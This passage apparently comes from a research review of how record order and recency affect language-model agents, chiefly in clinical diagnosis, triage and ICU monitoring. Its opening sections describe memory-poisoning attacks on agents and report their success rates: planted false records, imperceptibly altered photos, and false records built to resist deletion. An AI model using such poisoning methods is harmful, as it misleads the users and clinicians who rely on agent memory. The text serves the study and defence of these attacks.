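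The study covers one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack, and both models are old and small. Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory would hold far more records, but that depends on what those records are about. Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed false records with harmless ones, yet searches on related subjects almost always found the false ones. A thousand records about other patients would not make a false record about this patient harder to retrieve. If a false record gives the user a preference on a subject they have never mentioned, the memory may hold no correct record to retrieve instead.

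Planting more records does not reliably overcome the correct ones. Planting four records instead of two made no clear difference when the hospital agent retrieved only three. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) found something similar with images in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* They altered users' photos too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a model would describe them as something else and the agent would store a false record. With one altered image for each type of question, the attack succeeded 36 to 40 percent of the time across four memory systems. With five per type, the rate fell in three systems and rose to 59 percent in the other.

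### Whether a late record has an advantage

If recency itself helped an attacker, a planted record should work best when the question comes immediately afterwards. Bouzidi and colleagues tested this by adding zero, three or six genuine conversation turns between the planted image and the question. They used two memory systems. NGMemory links records with similar meanings and follows the links when it searches, while UniversalRAG first decides whether a question needs text or images and then searches by similarity. For comparison, they also planted the image that the altered photo was meant to imitate. The attack success rates were:

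| System and image | 0 turns later | 3 turns later | 6 turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGMemory, altered photo | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| NGMemory, imitated image | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| UniversalRAG, altered photo | 65 | 45 | 75 |
| UniversalRAG, imitated image | 45 | 50 | 75 |

The rate was never highest when the question came immediately. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that distance makes no difference in NGMemory but strengthens the attack in UniversalRAG. The evidence for an increase in UniversalRAG is weak. They describe a steady rise, but the rate for altered photos first fell from 65 to 45 percent. Every rate is a multiple of 5, which suggests about 20 questions per condition. If so, a rise from 45 to 75 percent means 15 successes instead of 9, which could be chance ($p \approx 0.11$ on Fisher's exact test, treating the conditions as independent).

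They say the rise happens because later turns reduce competition from recent correct records during the search. But UniversalRAG retrieved the planted record 95 percent of the time at every distance, so any change in success must have come from how the model used the record. The test also covers only one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and one set of conversations.

Neither system's search considers a record's age, so there was little reason to expect a recent record to have an advantage. The result does not contradict MemForm, where the last record had a large effect because the memory merged each record into a single preference. In that kind of memory, a record has the advantage of being last only until another record is added. The attack's low success rate when the last record supported the correct action suggests that one later genuine record can often undo it.

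A planted record can last much longer in a memory that stores records separately. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack study with the same name as the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, tested false records after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of harmless conversation. The attack's success rate stayed high while the memory summarised, updated and deleted records. The attack made the false records dissimilar to genuine ones, so later updates were less likely to overwrite them. It also made them look important, so the memory was less likely to delete them. Summarising lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93 to 81 percent.

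Bouzidi and colleagues warn against relying on age to make planted records harmless. They did not test a memory that discounts old records, so their experiment can't show whether one would be safer. Discounting by age would help little if the memory reset a record's age at each retrieval, as Generative Agents does.

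## Diagnosis and triage when the same findings arrive in a different order

In hospitals, the order of findings varies without anyone intending it, unlike the order of records that an attacker arranges. One doctor writes up the examination before the blood results, another does the reverse, and a scan may come back before or after either. Diagnosis is a good test of order dependence because the right answer usually stays the same when the order changes. Order matters for the potassium results in the hospital example because they describe a level that changed. But a fever, a tender abdomen and a high white cell count from one visit all bear on a single illness, so their order should not change the diagnosis.

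The order of events can affect a diagnosis. For example, pain that starts near the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen suggests appendicitis. But a note normally states such a sequence explicitly, so moving the sentence doesn't remove the information. A fair test moves whole findings without rewording them. It should also count changed diagnoses, which average accuracy can hide, as in the memory tests by Xu and colleagues.

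### Early tests

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested three models of the Llama 2 generation on real hospital records from 2,400 patients, each with one of four causes of abdominal pain. The models read the patient's account of the illness first, then the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging reports in each of the six possible orders. The records contained only the first result of each laboratory test, so they did not show how values changed over the hospital stay.

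Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 percentage points depending on the order of the findings, far more than chance would explain with 538 such patients. The largest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both for gallbladder inflammation. Each model's best order differed from disease to disease, so no fixed order would have solved the problem, and a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis first to choose the best one.

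*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) also tested "recency bias", but in a different sense. The researchers added a sentence after each of 1,273 medical licensing exam questions, telling the model that it had recently diagnosed a similar patient with a particular condition, which was always a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 12.9 points across six models. The findings stayed in the same order, so the drop shows the influence of a recent case, much like a misleading record in an agent's memory. Six other misleading sentences in the same position lowered average accuracy by 8.1 to 24.9 points, so the effect depended heavily on the sentence's content.

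### When the model can answer before it has seen everything

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which findings arrive one at a time. Its 1,050 cases come from published case reports. Each case has ten possible diagnoses, and the average case has about 26 findings. After every finding, the model either waits for the next one or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three separate models marked the point where the findings first rule out all nine wrong diagnoses, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases where the three agreed exactly. This point came after 21 findings on average.

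The researchers reordered each case by shuffling only the findings that came before the decisive one. They created up to four new orders per case, first by shuffling findings within each stage of the medical work-up and then, if they needed more, by shuffling all the earlier findings together. A model that waits for the decisive finding has therefore read the same findings, whichever order it was given.

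Feng and colleagues compared the outcome in each new order with the outcome in the original order. They counted a difference if the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders. Between 29.0 and 52.9 percent of outcomes differed, depending on the model.

Not all of this sensitivity is specific to the order of findings. In a separate control, Feng and colleagues kept the findings the same and changed only which letter stood for which diagnosis. This altered 9.7 to 28.8 percent of outcomes, even though the letters have no medical meaning. The reordering figures also include ordinary disagreement between repeated runs, which Xu and colleagues subtracted from theirs.

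Early answers explain much of the rest, because a model that answers before the decisive finding has read different evidence in each order. Suppose that 20 findings come before the decisive one and a model answers after reading five. If both orders are fully random, the two sets of five will share 1.25 findings on average ($5 \times 5 / 20$). Shuffling within stages would leave more overlap, but the model could still have read quite different findings in each run. The share of cases answered early ranged from 15.8 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B.

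Feng and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the model reached the decisive finding in both orders. At that point, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the ten diagnoses, on a copy of the conversation so that measuring could not affect the model's later choices. They compared the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for completely different ones. The average divergence ranged from 0.009 to 0.044 across models. The models had therefore formed similar beliefs from the same findings, yet 6.2 to 20.6 percent of final outcomes differed between orders. These ranges exclude Qwen3-8B, which reached the decisive finding in both orders in only seven cases.

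The models that most often failed to answer also had the most remaining disagreement. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns refer to the original order:

| Model | Answered early | Never answered | Outcome differed despite reaching the decisive finding in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41 | 10 | 13.8 |
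| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 18 | 15.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 31 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16 | 34 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 37 | 20.6 |

The last two columns rise together across all eight models. This suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from models answering in one order and waiting indefinitely in the other, although eight models are too few to prove it. If so, once a model had all the findings, their order had more effect on whether it gave a diagnosis than on which diagnosis it favoured.

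Extended reasoning made early answers more common here, although it had reduced position effects in the document tests described earlier. With it, seven models answered early in 94.1 to 99.7 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6 to 97.3 percent, and its accuracy fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Feng and colleagues ran the order test without extended reasoning, but a model that answers this early would probably depend even more on order.

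Another experiment used a program to stop models from answering early. In cases where a model had originally done so, the program turned each early answer into a request to wait, and accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. A hospital could not use this program, because someone would have to specify the decisive finding in advance.

### Checking a diagnosis before submitting it

Feng and colleagues then built a version that does not need that knowledge. At every step, the model sees all the findings so far and reference pages on how to tell similar diseases apart. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model checks whether the findings support it over the alternatives and whether anything important is missing. The second call must quote the findings it relies on, and a program checks that the quotations exactly match the patient's record. The system submits a diagnosis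 only if it passes both checks.

Across five models, the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering fell from between 28.5 and 44.5 percent to between 0.9 and 4.5 percent. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, which on its own had left 59.8 percent of cases unanswered:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Alone | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changed after reordering | 44.5 | 2.9 |
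| Answered early | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Never answered | 59.8 | 8.4 |
| Accuracy | 34.2 | 85.3 |

The checks barely changed how often Opus answered early, so its greater stability must have come from something else, most likely from answering far more often. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the second call lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points across the five models, and removing the reference pages lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5 points. These figures do not show which of the two parts made the system less sensitive to order.

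### A score that rewards useful findings early

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tried to separate the effect of having the right findings from the effect of their order. The experiment compared two sets of facts for each of 100 cases. The first set contained what a model had learned from six requests for information, some of which produced nothing new. The second contained the six facts that a model picked as most useful after seeing the whole case except the diagnosis.

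A model then diagnosed each patient six times, in a fresh call each time. It saw one fact in the first call, two in the second, and so on. With $z_c(k)$ equal to 1 if the diagnosis of patient $c$ from the first $k$ facts was correct and 0 if it was not, the score for $N$ patients is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{6} z_c(k)$$

This is the average accuracy over the six calls. If the first set contained fewer than six facts, the later calls repeated the same evidence. The results, as percentages, were:

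| Facts | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered through requests | As gathered | 34.3 |
| Gathered through requests | Most useful first | 43.7 |
| Picked from the whole case | Most useful first | 70.3 |
| Picked from the whole case | Reversed | 44.3 |

Reversing the picked facts lowered the score by 26.0 points (95 percent interval 20.2 to 32.0), about as much as replacing them with the gathered ones. The score includes diagnoses made before the model has seen all six facts, so this drop does not mean that 26 percent of patients received a different diagnosis from the same six facts. Suppose a model is right whenever it has seen one decisive fact. Its diagnosis from all six facts is then the same in any order. But if the decisive fact is in position $r$, the model is right only in the last $7-r$ calls, so its score is $(7-r)/6$, which is 100 percent if the fact comes first and 17 percent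 if it comes last.

The experiment therefore mainly shows how much earlier a model can reach the right diagnosis if the useful facts come first. That still matters for an agent that may stop early, as the models in Feng's test did. It is also unclear which model made the diagnoses, because the paper names GPT-5.5 in one place and DeepSeek V3.2 in another.

### The chief complaint in emergency triage

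Emergency department staff use triage to decide how urgently each patient needs care. A nurse usually starts by asking for the chief complaint, the main reason for the visit, and then asks about medical history and takes measurements such as heart rate. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models growing portions of 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations based on real hospital records. The first portion was the four opening turns, which include the chief complaint, and each later portion added another quarter of the rest of the conversation. Each model assigned a triage level after every portion, in a separate call and without seeing its earlier answers.

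They measured how well the levels matched those in the hospital records with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of patients with true level $i$ and predicted level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the predictions were unrelated to the true levels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the distance between levels is squared, mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

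The models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 with the complete hospital record, but between 0.316 and 0.473 with only the opening of the conversation. When given the full conversation instead of the opening, four models showed no clear change and both Qwen models got worse. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, which would be a primacy effect.

They tested this by changing the conversations. One version jumbled the order but kept each pair of turns together, a second moved the opening to the end, and a third removed the opening. The table gives the change in kappa compared with the original conversation:

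| Model | Jumbled, first four turns shown | Jumbled, all shown | Complaint moved to the end, all shown | Complaint removed, all the rest shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.124 | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.092 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.022 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.253 | −0.016 | −0.034 | −0.089 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.153 | −0.001 | +0.013 | −0.010 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | −0.219 | +0.018 | −0.026 | −0.062 |
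| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.163 | −0.016 | −0.020 | −0.040 |

Jumbling often moves the complaint out of the first four turns, which leaves the model with less useful information, so the large drops in the first column are not evidence of a primacy effect. When the model can see the whole conversation, neither jumbling it nor moving the complaint to the end makes a clear difference. The complaint's content therefore seems to matter more than its position. However, kappa, like average accuracy, could stay the same even if many individual patients' levels changed.

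Removing the content of the conversation's opening clearly hurt Gemma-4-E4B and the two Qwen models. For the other three models, the loss was at most 0.022 and could have been chance. Deleting up to half of the later conversation changed the final kappa by at most 0.023 in any model. Different parts of a conversation probably repeat much of the same information.

The four open models also changed their estimates as the conversation went on, but on average in the wrong direction. Srirag and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the true level. It rose by 0.74 to 1.82 on average between the opening and the full conversation, which means that the typical probability of the true level fell to between about a half and a sixth of its earlier value. If the models had been stuck on their first impression, their probabilities would have stayed roughly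 the same.

Three emergency clinicians did far better than the models on 50 of the same conversations, scoring 0.887 to 0.943 against 0.295 for the best model, so the conversations contained enough information for a good decision. In this part of the study, both the clinicians and the models could choose when to assign a level. Most models decided after a quarter or half of the conversation that followed the opening, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The comparison does not show whether clinicians are less sensitive to order, because they read each conversation only in its original order. Srirag and colleagues cite earlier work that documents anchoring among emergency physicians, so people may have the problem too.

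### Swapping the halves of an appendicitis note

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) compares ordinary language models with a hybrid system for diagnosing appendicitis in children. In the hybrid, a small language model only copies facts from the patient's note into a table with fixed columns, such as temperature and white cell count. A program discards impossible values, and XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, makes the prediction. XGBoost receives the table rather than the note, so the order of the sentences can affect the prediction only if the language model copies different values.

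Bateni and Abdolali created the notes from the records of two German hospitals by inserting each patient's data into a template and having a model reword the result. For the order test, they swapped the two halves of the template before the rewording. This does not isolate the effect of order, because the swapped notes also differ in wording and the rewording introduced errors in about 3 percent of the facts they checked.

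The table gives accuracy in percent:

| System | Regensburg, usual order | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, usual order | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
| o3-pro | 75.2 | 51.5 | 72.4 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Hybrid | 85.1 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.4 |

Swapping the halves made these four language models less accurate at the Regensburg hospital and more accurate at the Düsseldorf one, partly because GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed appendicitis more often at both. The number of patients GPT-5.5 diagnosed with it rose from 103 to 124 in Regensburg and from 162 to 209 in Düsseldorf. Only 43 percent of the Regensburg patients had appendicitis, compared with 76 percent in Düsseldorf, so the additional diagnoses were much more likely to be right in Düsseldorf.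 Testing at only one hospital could have suggested that the new order was simply better or simply worse.

The hybrid was steadier, losing 4.4 points in Regensburg and 4.3 in Düsseldorf, while GPT-5.5 lost 12.4 in Regensburg and gained 8.9 in Düsseldorf. But GPT-5.5 and o3-pro were both more accurate than the hybrid on the swapped Düsseldorf notes. The hybrid's accuracy there was 76.4 percent, the same as a system would get by diagnosing appendicitis in every patient. On those notes, the hybrid missed only 17 children with appendicitis, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, but it raised more false alarms.

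### Whether early or late findings count for more

The clinical experiments all show that order can change a model's decision, but they show no consistent preference for early or late findings. In Hager's study, the best order depended on the disease. Swapping the appendicitis notes had opposite effects at two hospitals, and moving the chief complaint to the end of a full conversation made little difference. Feng's reordering test counted how many outcomes changed but did not measure which findings gained influence.

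A late finding can still change a diagnosis. Ling took cases that a model had diagnosed incorrectly and added one missing fact to the end of the list, either the fact that the model had ranked most useful in hindsight or a comparison fact from the same case. The useful fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than the comparison fact. This advantage was not clearly different after one request for information than after twelve, but that comparison covers only 33 cases.

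A late finding can also mislead models. Feng and colleagues followed the decisive finding with one that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, and tested a strong and a weak version of it. In one case, dye injected into a woman's uterus had appeared in her large bowel, which revealed an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel. The added finding was an inflamed cervix, which suggests a different condition but cannot explain the dye. Across 318 cases, models ranked the correct diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 points less often with the strong version than with the weak one.

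In both tests, the prompt did not include an earlier diagnosis by the model. An agent that follows a patient over several days may also have its previous risk estimate in its prompt, which could make a late finding less likely to change its estimate.

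## Clinical agents that read a growing patient record

The diagnostic tests above reorder a fixed set of findings, but a hospital record grows while an agent is using it. Many newer entries, such as a change of treatment, should replace older ones. But the newest entry can also be outdated or wrong. A laboratory result may arrive late (as in the potassium example), a doctor may copy yesterday's assessment into today's note without checking it, or a clerk may file a letter under the wrong patient.

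Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty with patients' own statements, which are current but prone to errors of recall, whereas the hospital record is medically validated but often out of date. They warn that it can be unsafe for a memory to overwrite older facts with the user's latest statement. If a patient forgets an old reaction to penicillin and tells the agent they have no allergies, the allergy should stay in the memory.

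The agent's own risk estimates, alerts and summaries can also appear in its next prompt, where an early mistake may look like evidence.

### What an intensive-care agent reads

ICUGuardian, which Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, reassesses intensive-care patients every hour and alerts clinicians when a patient deteriorates or may soon need treatment. Fixed rules decide which parts of its memory go into the prompt:

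| Part of the memory | What the model reads by default |
|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | All of it |
| Current state | The latest description of each organ system |
| Measurements over time | Everything from the last 6 hours, and up to eight records per variable from the 6 hours before that |
| Alerts | Up to 12 of the most recent, from the past 12 hours |
| Questions and answers | The 12 most recent |
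| Summaries | Up to four of the most recent, each covering about 12 hours |

The step that decides on alerts uses all of these except the questions and answers. It also receives a snapshot of the latest vital signs, laboratory results from the past 24 hours and current treatments.

Four summaries reach back about 48 hours, so an event from the first day of a four-day stay will be in the prompt only if the description of the current state still mentions it or the agent uses its tools to search older records for it. The agent has to recognise that it needs to search.

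The memory keeps alerts apart from facts about the patient, so that the model doesn't treat its own warning as a confirmed event. Ordinary program code also blocks repeat alerts for an unresolved problem unless the memory contains evidence, newer than the last alert, that the patient is getting worse.

Yang and colleagues tested ICUGuardian by replaying 100 hospital stays hour by hour. It anticipated 78.7 percent of 61 new treatments and issued 271 treatment alerts. The same language model working as a single agent anticipated 41.0 percent and issued 876 alerts. The gap was wider for deterioration that involved several organs or required comparison with earlier values to detect. ICUGuardian detected 71.4 percent of these events and the single agent 13.1 percent. The single agent could save notes, but it lacked ICUGuardian's structured memory and its division of work between several model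 calls, so the comparison doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

The replay also left out some of the difficulties of a real record. It excluded free-text notes, so the agent encountered no copied or misfiled ones. In two of the three databases, it released laboratory results at the time of sample collection, so the agent could see them before clinicians did and never had to account for results that arrived late. In a sample of 46 alerts that doctors reviewed, the median alert came 4.84 hours before treatment began. Some of that lead may come from the early results.

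### The model's previous risk estimate

ICUGuardian's description of the current state includes its previous judgement about each possible treatment. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) examines how such a judgement affects the next one, using 2,000 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC database. Half of them later needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. The study matched each of these patients with one of the same sex and similar age, from the same type of unit, who did not need it.

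Zeng and Zhang had a model estimate, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the chance that a patient would start ventilation within the next 24 hours. For patients who were later ventilated, they used only the assessments made before ventilation began. The model made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

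Zeng and Zhang measured error as the difference between the model's estimate and the outcome, counting ventilation as 100 percent and no ventilation as 0. Among 4,580 assessments after the first, adding the previous assessment raised the error in 46.2 percent of cases, lowered it in 30.3 percent and did not change it in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The results were almost the same in a second set of 2,000 patients, for whom the model predicted the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. Error rose in 46.7 percent of those cases and fell in 28.8 percent.

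The average error also grew in seven other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Across all eight models, the increase ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 points and was largest in the main model. Larger models did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but slightly worse in MedGemma, a medical family. None of the eight is close to the strongest models now available.

Part of the harm may have little to do with the particular estimate that the model saw. Adding the previous assessment raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. A rise reduces the error for a patient who needs ventilation and increases it for one who doesn't, and at most half of the assessments came within 24 hours before ventilation. A general rise would therefore do more harm than good. If 31 percent of the assessments preceded ventilation within 24 hours, a uniform rise of 9.5 points would by itself increase the average error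 by 3.6 points:

$$9.5 \times (0.69 - 0.31) \approx 3.6$$

The main model was also a poor predictor. Given one case that led to ventilation and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the ventilated case only 54.5 percent of the time without its previous assessment and 54.1 percent with it. Its mean squared error was 0.281 without the assessment and 0.284 with it, both worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent. These experiments are more informative about what changes a model's estimate than about how a good clinical predictor would perform.

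### Changing only the earlier number

In ordinary use, the previous risk estimate and the patient's condition change together. Zeng and Zhang separated them by keeping the current data fixed and replacing the previous estimate with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. They left the rest of the previous assessment blank, so the model received a number without reasons.

Changing that number from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average (95 percent interval 25.7 to 26.6). With the blood-pressure drugs, the shift was 24.5 points. When the supplied number was closer to the wrong outcome, such as 90 percent for a patient who did not need ventilation, the average error was 59 points, compared with 33 when it was closer to the right one.

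There was little reason for the earlier estimate to influence the model, because it drew on little information that the current data lacked. The last assessment took place 24 hours after admission, and each assessment came with a summary of the previous 24 hours, including the latest, lowest, highest and median values. The current summary therefore covered nearly all the measurements behind a genuine earlier estimate, and a model that also gives weight to that estimate counts the same evidence twice. This is a primacy effect, although the early record is the model's own conclusion and not a measurement.

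About a third of the 80-point difference carried over to the next estimate. If a third carried over every time, the difference would shrink to about 9 points at the following assessment and 3 at the one after that, so the effect of a single bad estimate would fade within a few assessments. Old values lose influence in the same way in the running average from the ten-estimate example. But a real assessment also lists reasons, which might have a longer influence than a bare number, and a tendency to raise the estimate each time would not fade.

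A model's previous answer can even change the direction in which new information shifts its next answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (ICML 2026), models divided a medical resource between two people, then read the same case with one extra sentence about a patient. For three of the four models, the effect of that sentence depended on whether their previous answer was in the prompt, and the sentence often shifted the division in opposite directions with and without that answer.

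### Worsening and improvement

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse experiment, keeping the earlier assessment fixed and changing the new breathing measurements. A "strong" deterioration added 14 breaths a minute, lowered oxygen saturation by 7 points and increased the oxygen supply by 4 litres a minute. A strong improvement made the opposite changes. The average changes in estimated risk, in percentage points, were:

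| Change in the measurements | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The model usually revised its estimate in the right direction, and by more when the evidence was stronger. But it reacted more to bad news than to good news. An agent that does this would raise its estimate quickly when a patient deteriorates and lower it too slowly during recovery.

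A risk of 20 percent has 80 points of room to rise and only 20 to fall, which could create such a difference by itself. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available. With $P$ for the earlier risk in percent, the corrected difference is

$$A = \frac{\text{rise after worsening}}{100 - P} - \frac{\text{fall after improvement}}{P}$$

The imbalance averaged −0.03 for subtle changes, 0.06 for moderate ones and 0.16 for strong ones, so it disappeared for subtle changes but remained for larger ones.

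The measurements also have limited room to improve. Zeng and Zhang kept all values within physiological bounds, and a patient with an oxygen saturation of 97 percent can lose 7 points but gain only 3. Many of the strong improvements may therefore have been smaller than their paired deteriorations, which would produce an imbalance that grows with the intended strength. The experiment is good evidence that the model responds to new measurements, but weaker evidence that it responds differently to equally strong improvements and deteriorations.

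### Warnings in the prompt and a check on the evidence

Two prompts reduced the pull of the earlier assessment on the model's estimates, but neither clearly made the estimates more accurate. One asked the model to form an estimate from the current data before it looked at the earlier assessment. This reduced the pull by 1.4 points but did not clearly change the average error. The other warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. It reduced the pull by 1.3 points, but the average error rose by 0.4 points and the share of assessments that the history harmed rose by 4 points.

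Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule outside the model. It needs the estimate made without the earlier assessment, $P^{\text{alone}}$, and the one made with it, $P^{\text{history}}$. A program compares up to seven breathing and blood-gas measurements with their values at the previous assessment. Each contributes +1 if it has worsened by more than a set amount, −1 if it has improved by that much and 0 otherwise. With $C$ for the total and $k$ for a chosen threshold, the final estimate is

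$$P = \begin{cases} P^{\text{history}} & \text{if } |C| \ge k \text{ and } C \text{ has the same sign as } P^{\text{history}} - P^{\text{alone}} \\ P^{\text{alone}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model estimates 40 percent from the current data and 55 percent after reading its earlier assessment. Since that assessment, the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen by 3 points and the oxygen supply has risen by 2 litres a minute, so $C = 2$. With $k = 2$, the rule keeps the 55 percent estimate because the patient's condition has moved in the same direction as the estimate. If only the saturation had changed, the rule would return to 40 percent.

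Without the rule, 60.4 percent of the changes that affected accuracy made the estimate worse. With $k = 2$, the rule lowered this share to 46.9 percent. Random selections of the same number of changes averaged 60.4 percent, so the rule did select better changes. But it kept the history-based estimate in only 258 of the 4,580 assessments, or 5.6 percent. With $k = 3$, the share of harmful changes fell to 41.6 percent, but the rule kept the history-based estimate in only 1.7 percent of assessments.

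Even with $k = 2$, the average error was no lower than when the model never saw its earlier assessment. For this task, leaving that assessment out would have worked as well and required one model call instead of two. Leaving it out is less attractive for a long stay, where the old measurements no longer fit in the prompt and an earlier assessment may be the only information the model has about them.

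### Outdated laboratory values

An agent can also use a stale value even when the current one is in the record. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a test from the records of 91 patients who had been in hospital at least eight times. The average record spanned 5.8 years and contained 2,125 laboratory measurements. The test has 188 multiple-choice questions, which cover single facts, changes over time and problems that need knowledge from several medical specialties.

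One question is about a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer is 38.6 seconds, but three systems answered 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. A doctor who believed that figure might think the patient was at risk of bleeding. One of the three systems gave the earlier result even though its prompt contained the complete record in chronological order, with the correct value after the wrong one.

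Chan and colleagues sorted each system's errors into outdated evidence, missed evidence and invented evidence. Multiplying the outdated share by the system's overall error rate gives a rough number of outdated answers per 100 questions:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Outdated share of errors (%) | Outdated answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record in the prompt | 70.5 | 55 | 16 |
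| Ordinary document search | 48.9 | 54 | 27 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 60 | 37 |
| MemGPT | 61.1 | 41 | 16 |
| Zep | 73.1 | 72 | 19 |
| MDAgents | 86.2 | 80 | 11 |
| Med-SRAF | 78.7 | 64 | 14 |
| ClinicalAgents | 91.5 | 57 | 5 |

Outdated errors make up a larger share of total errors for MDAgents than for any other system, but MDAgents has the second-lowest number of them because it makes few errors of any kind. The rows for Mem0, MemGPT and Zep report results for simplified versions that Chan and colleagues wrote to imitate each system's approach. Their version of Zep ranks facts by matching keywords, while the original uses a graph that tracks time. The results in these three rows are therefore weak evidence about the products themselves.

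MedCache, proposed by Chan and colleagues, stores each fact with the time it describes, the time it became available and the period for which it is valid. When a question arrives, MedCache works out which facts applied at that moment and keeps a series of older values only where the trend matters. It then selects the parts of the record that belong to the relevant specialties. MedCache answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly, about four more questions than ClinicalAgents, and read roughly a quarter as much text. In a separate run, removing the validity step lowered accuracy on questions about changes over time from 93.5 to 71.7 percent.

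Chan and colleagues then added old laboratory values and facts from unrelated specialties to the record, none of which affected the correct answers. With 20 old values and 100 unrelated facts, accuracy fell from 54.2 to 20.8 percent for document search, from 41.7 to 33.3 percent for the complete record, and from 41.7 to 37.5 percent for a memory of the latest entries. MedCache stayed at 70.8 percent. All of these figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 questions, so the drop for the complete record may be just two answers. Because the test added both kinds of distraction together, its results don't show how much the old values alone reduced accuracy.

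### Recent, complete or selected history

If old values cause errors, an agent could read only the latest part of the record. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), using artificial doctor–patient conversations based on 100 real hospital histories with an average of 29.5 admissions each. Four small open models answered 1,000 questions using the complete history, the latest admissions, or material selected by a similarity search. The search covered excerpts of the conversations, short facts that a model had extracted from them, or both. Every method except the complete history had a limit of 7,000 tokens.

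The latest admissions worked well when the answer was recent and poorly when it was old. These are the percentages of correct answers by the number of admissions between the evidence and the end of the history:

| Model | Latest admissions, evidence 0–2 back | Latest admissions, evidence 21 or more back | Best search method, evidence 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 36.1 | 61.1 |
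| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.3 | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8 | 39.8 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9 | 53.8 | 62.8 |

An average admission takes up about 1,200 tokens, so a 7,000-token window holds around six. Evidence from 21 admissions ago would almost never be in that window, yet the models gave the right answer a third to a half of the time. They may have used later mentions of the same fact or general medical knowledge, or the model that graded the answers may have been lenient. The nearest group appears to contain only 37 questions. In a statistical test across all distances, Llama was the only model whose accuracy fell clearly faster with the latest admissions than with the excerpt search.

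About 29 percent of the questions rested on a false premise, and the right response was to reject it. The next table averages three models and omits Mistral-7B, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the complete history.

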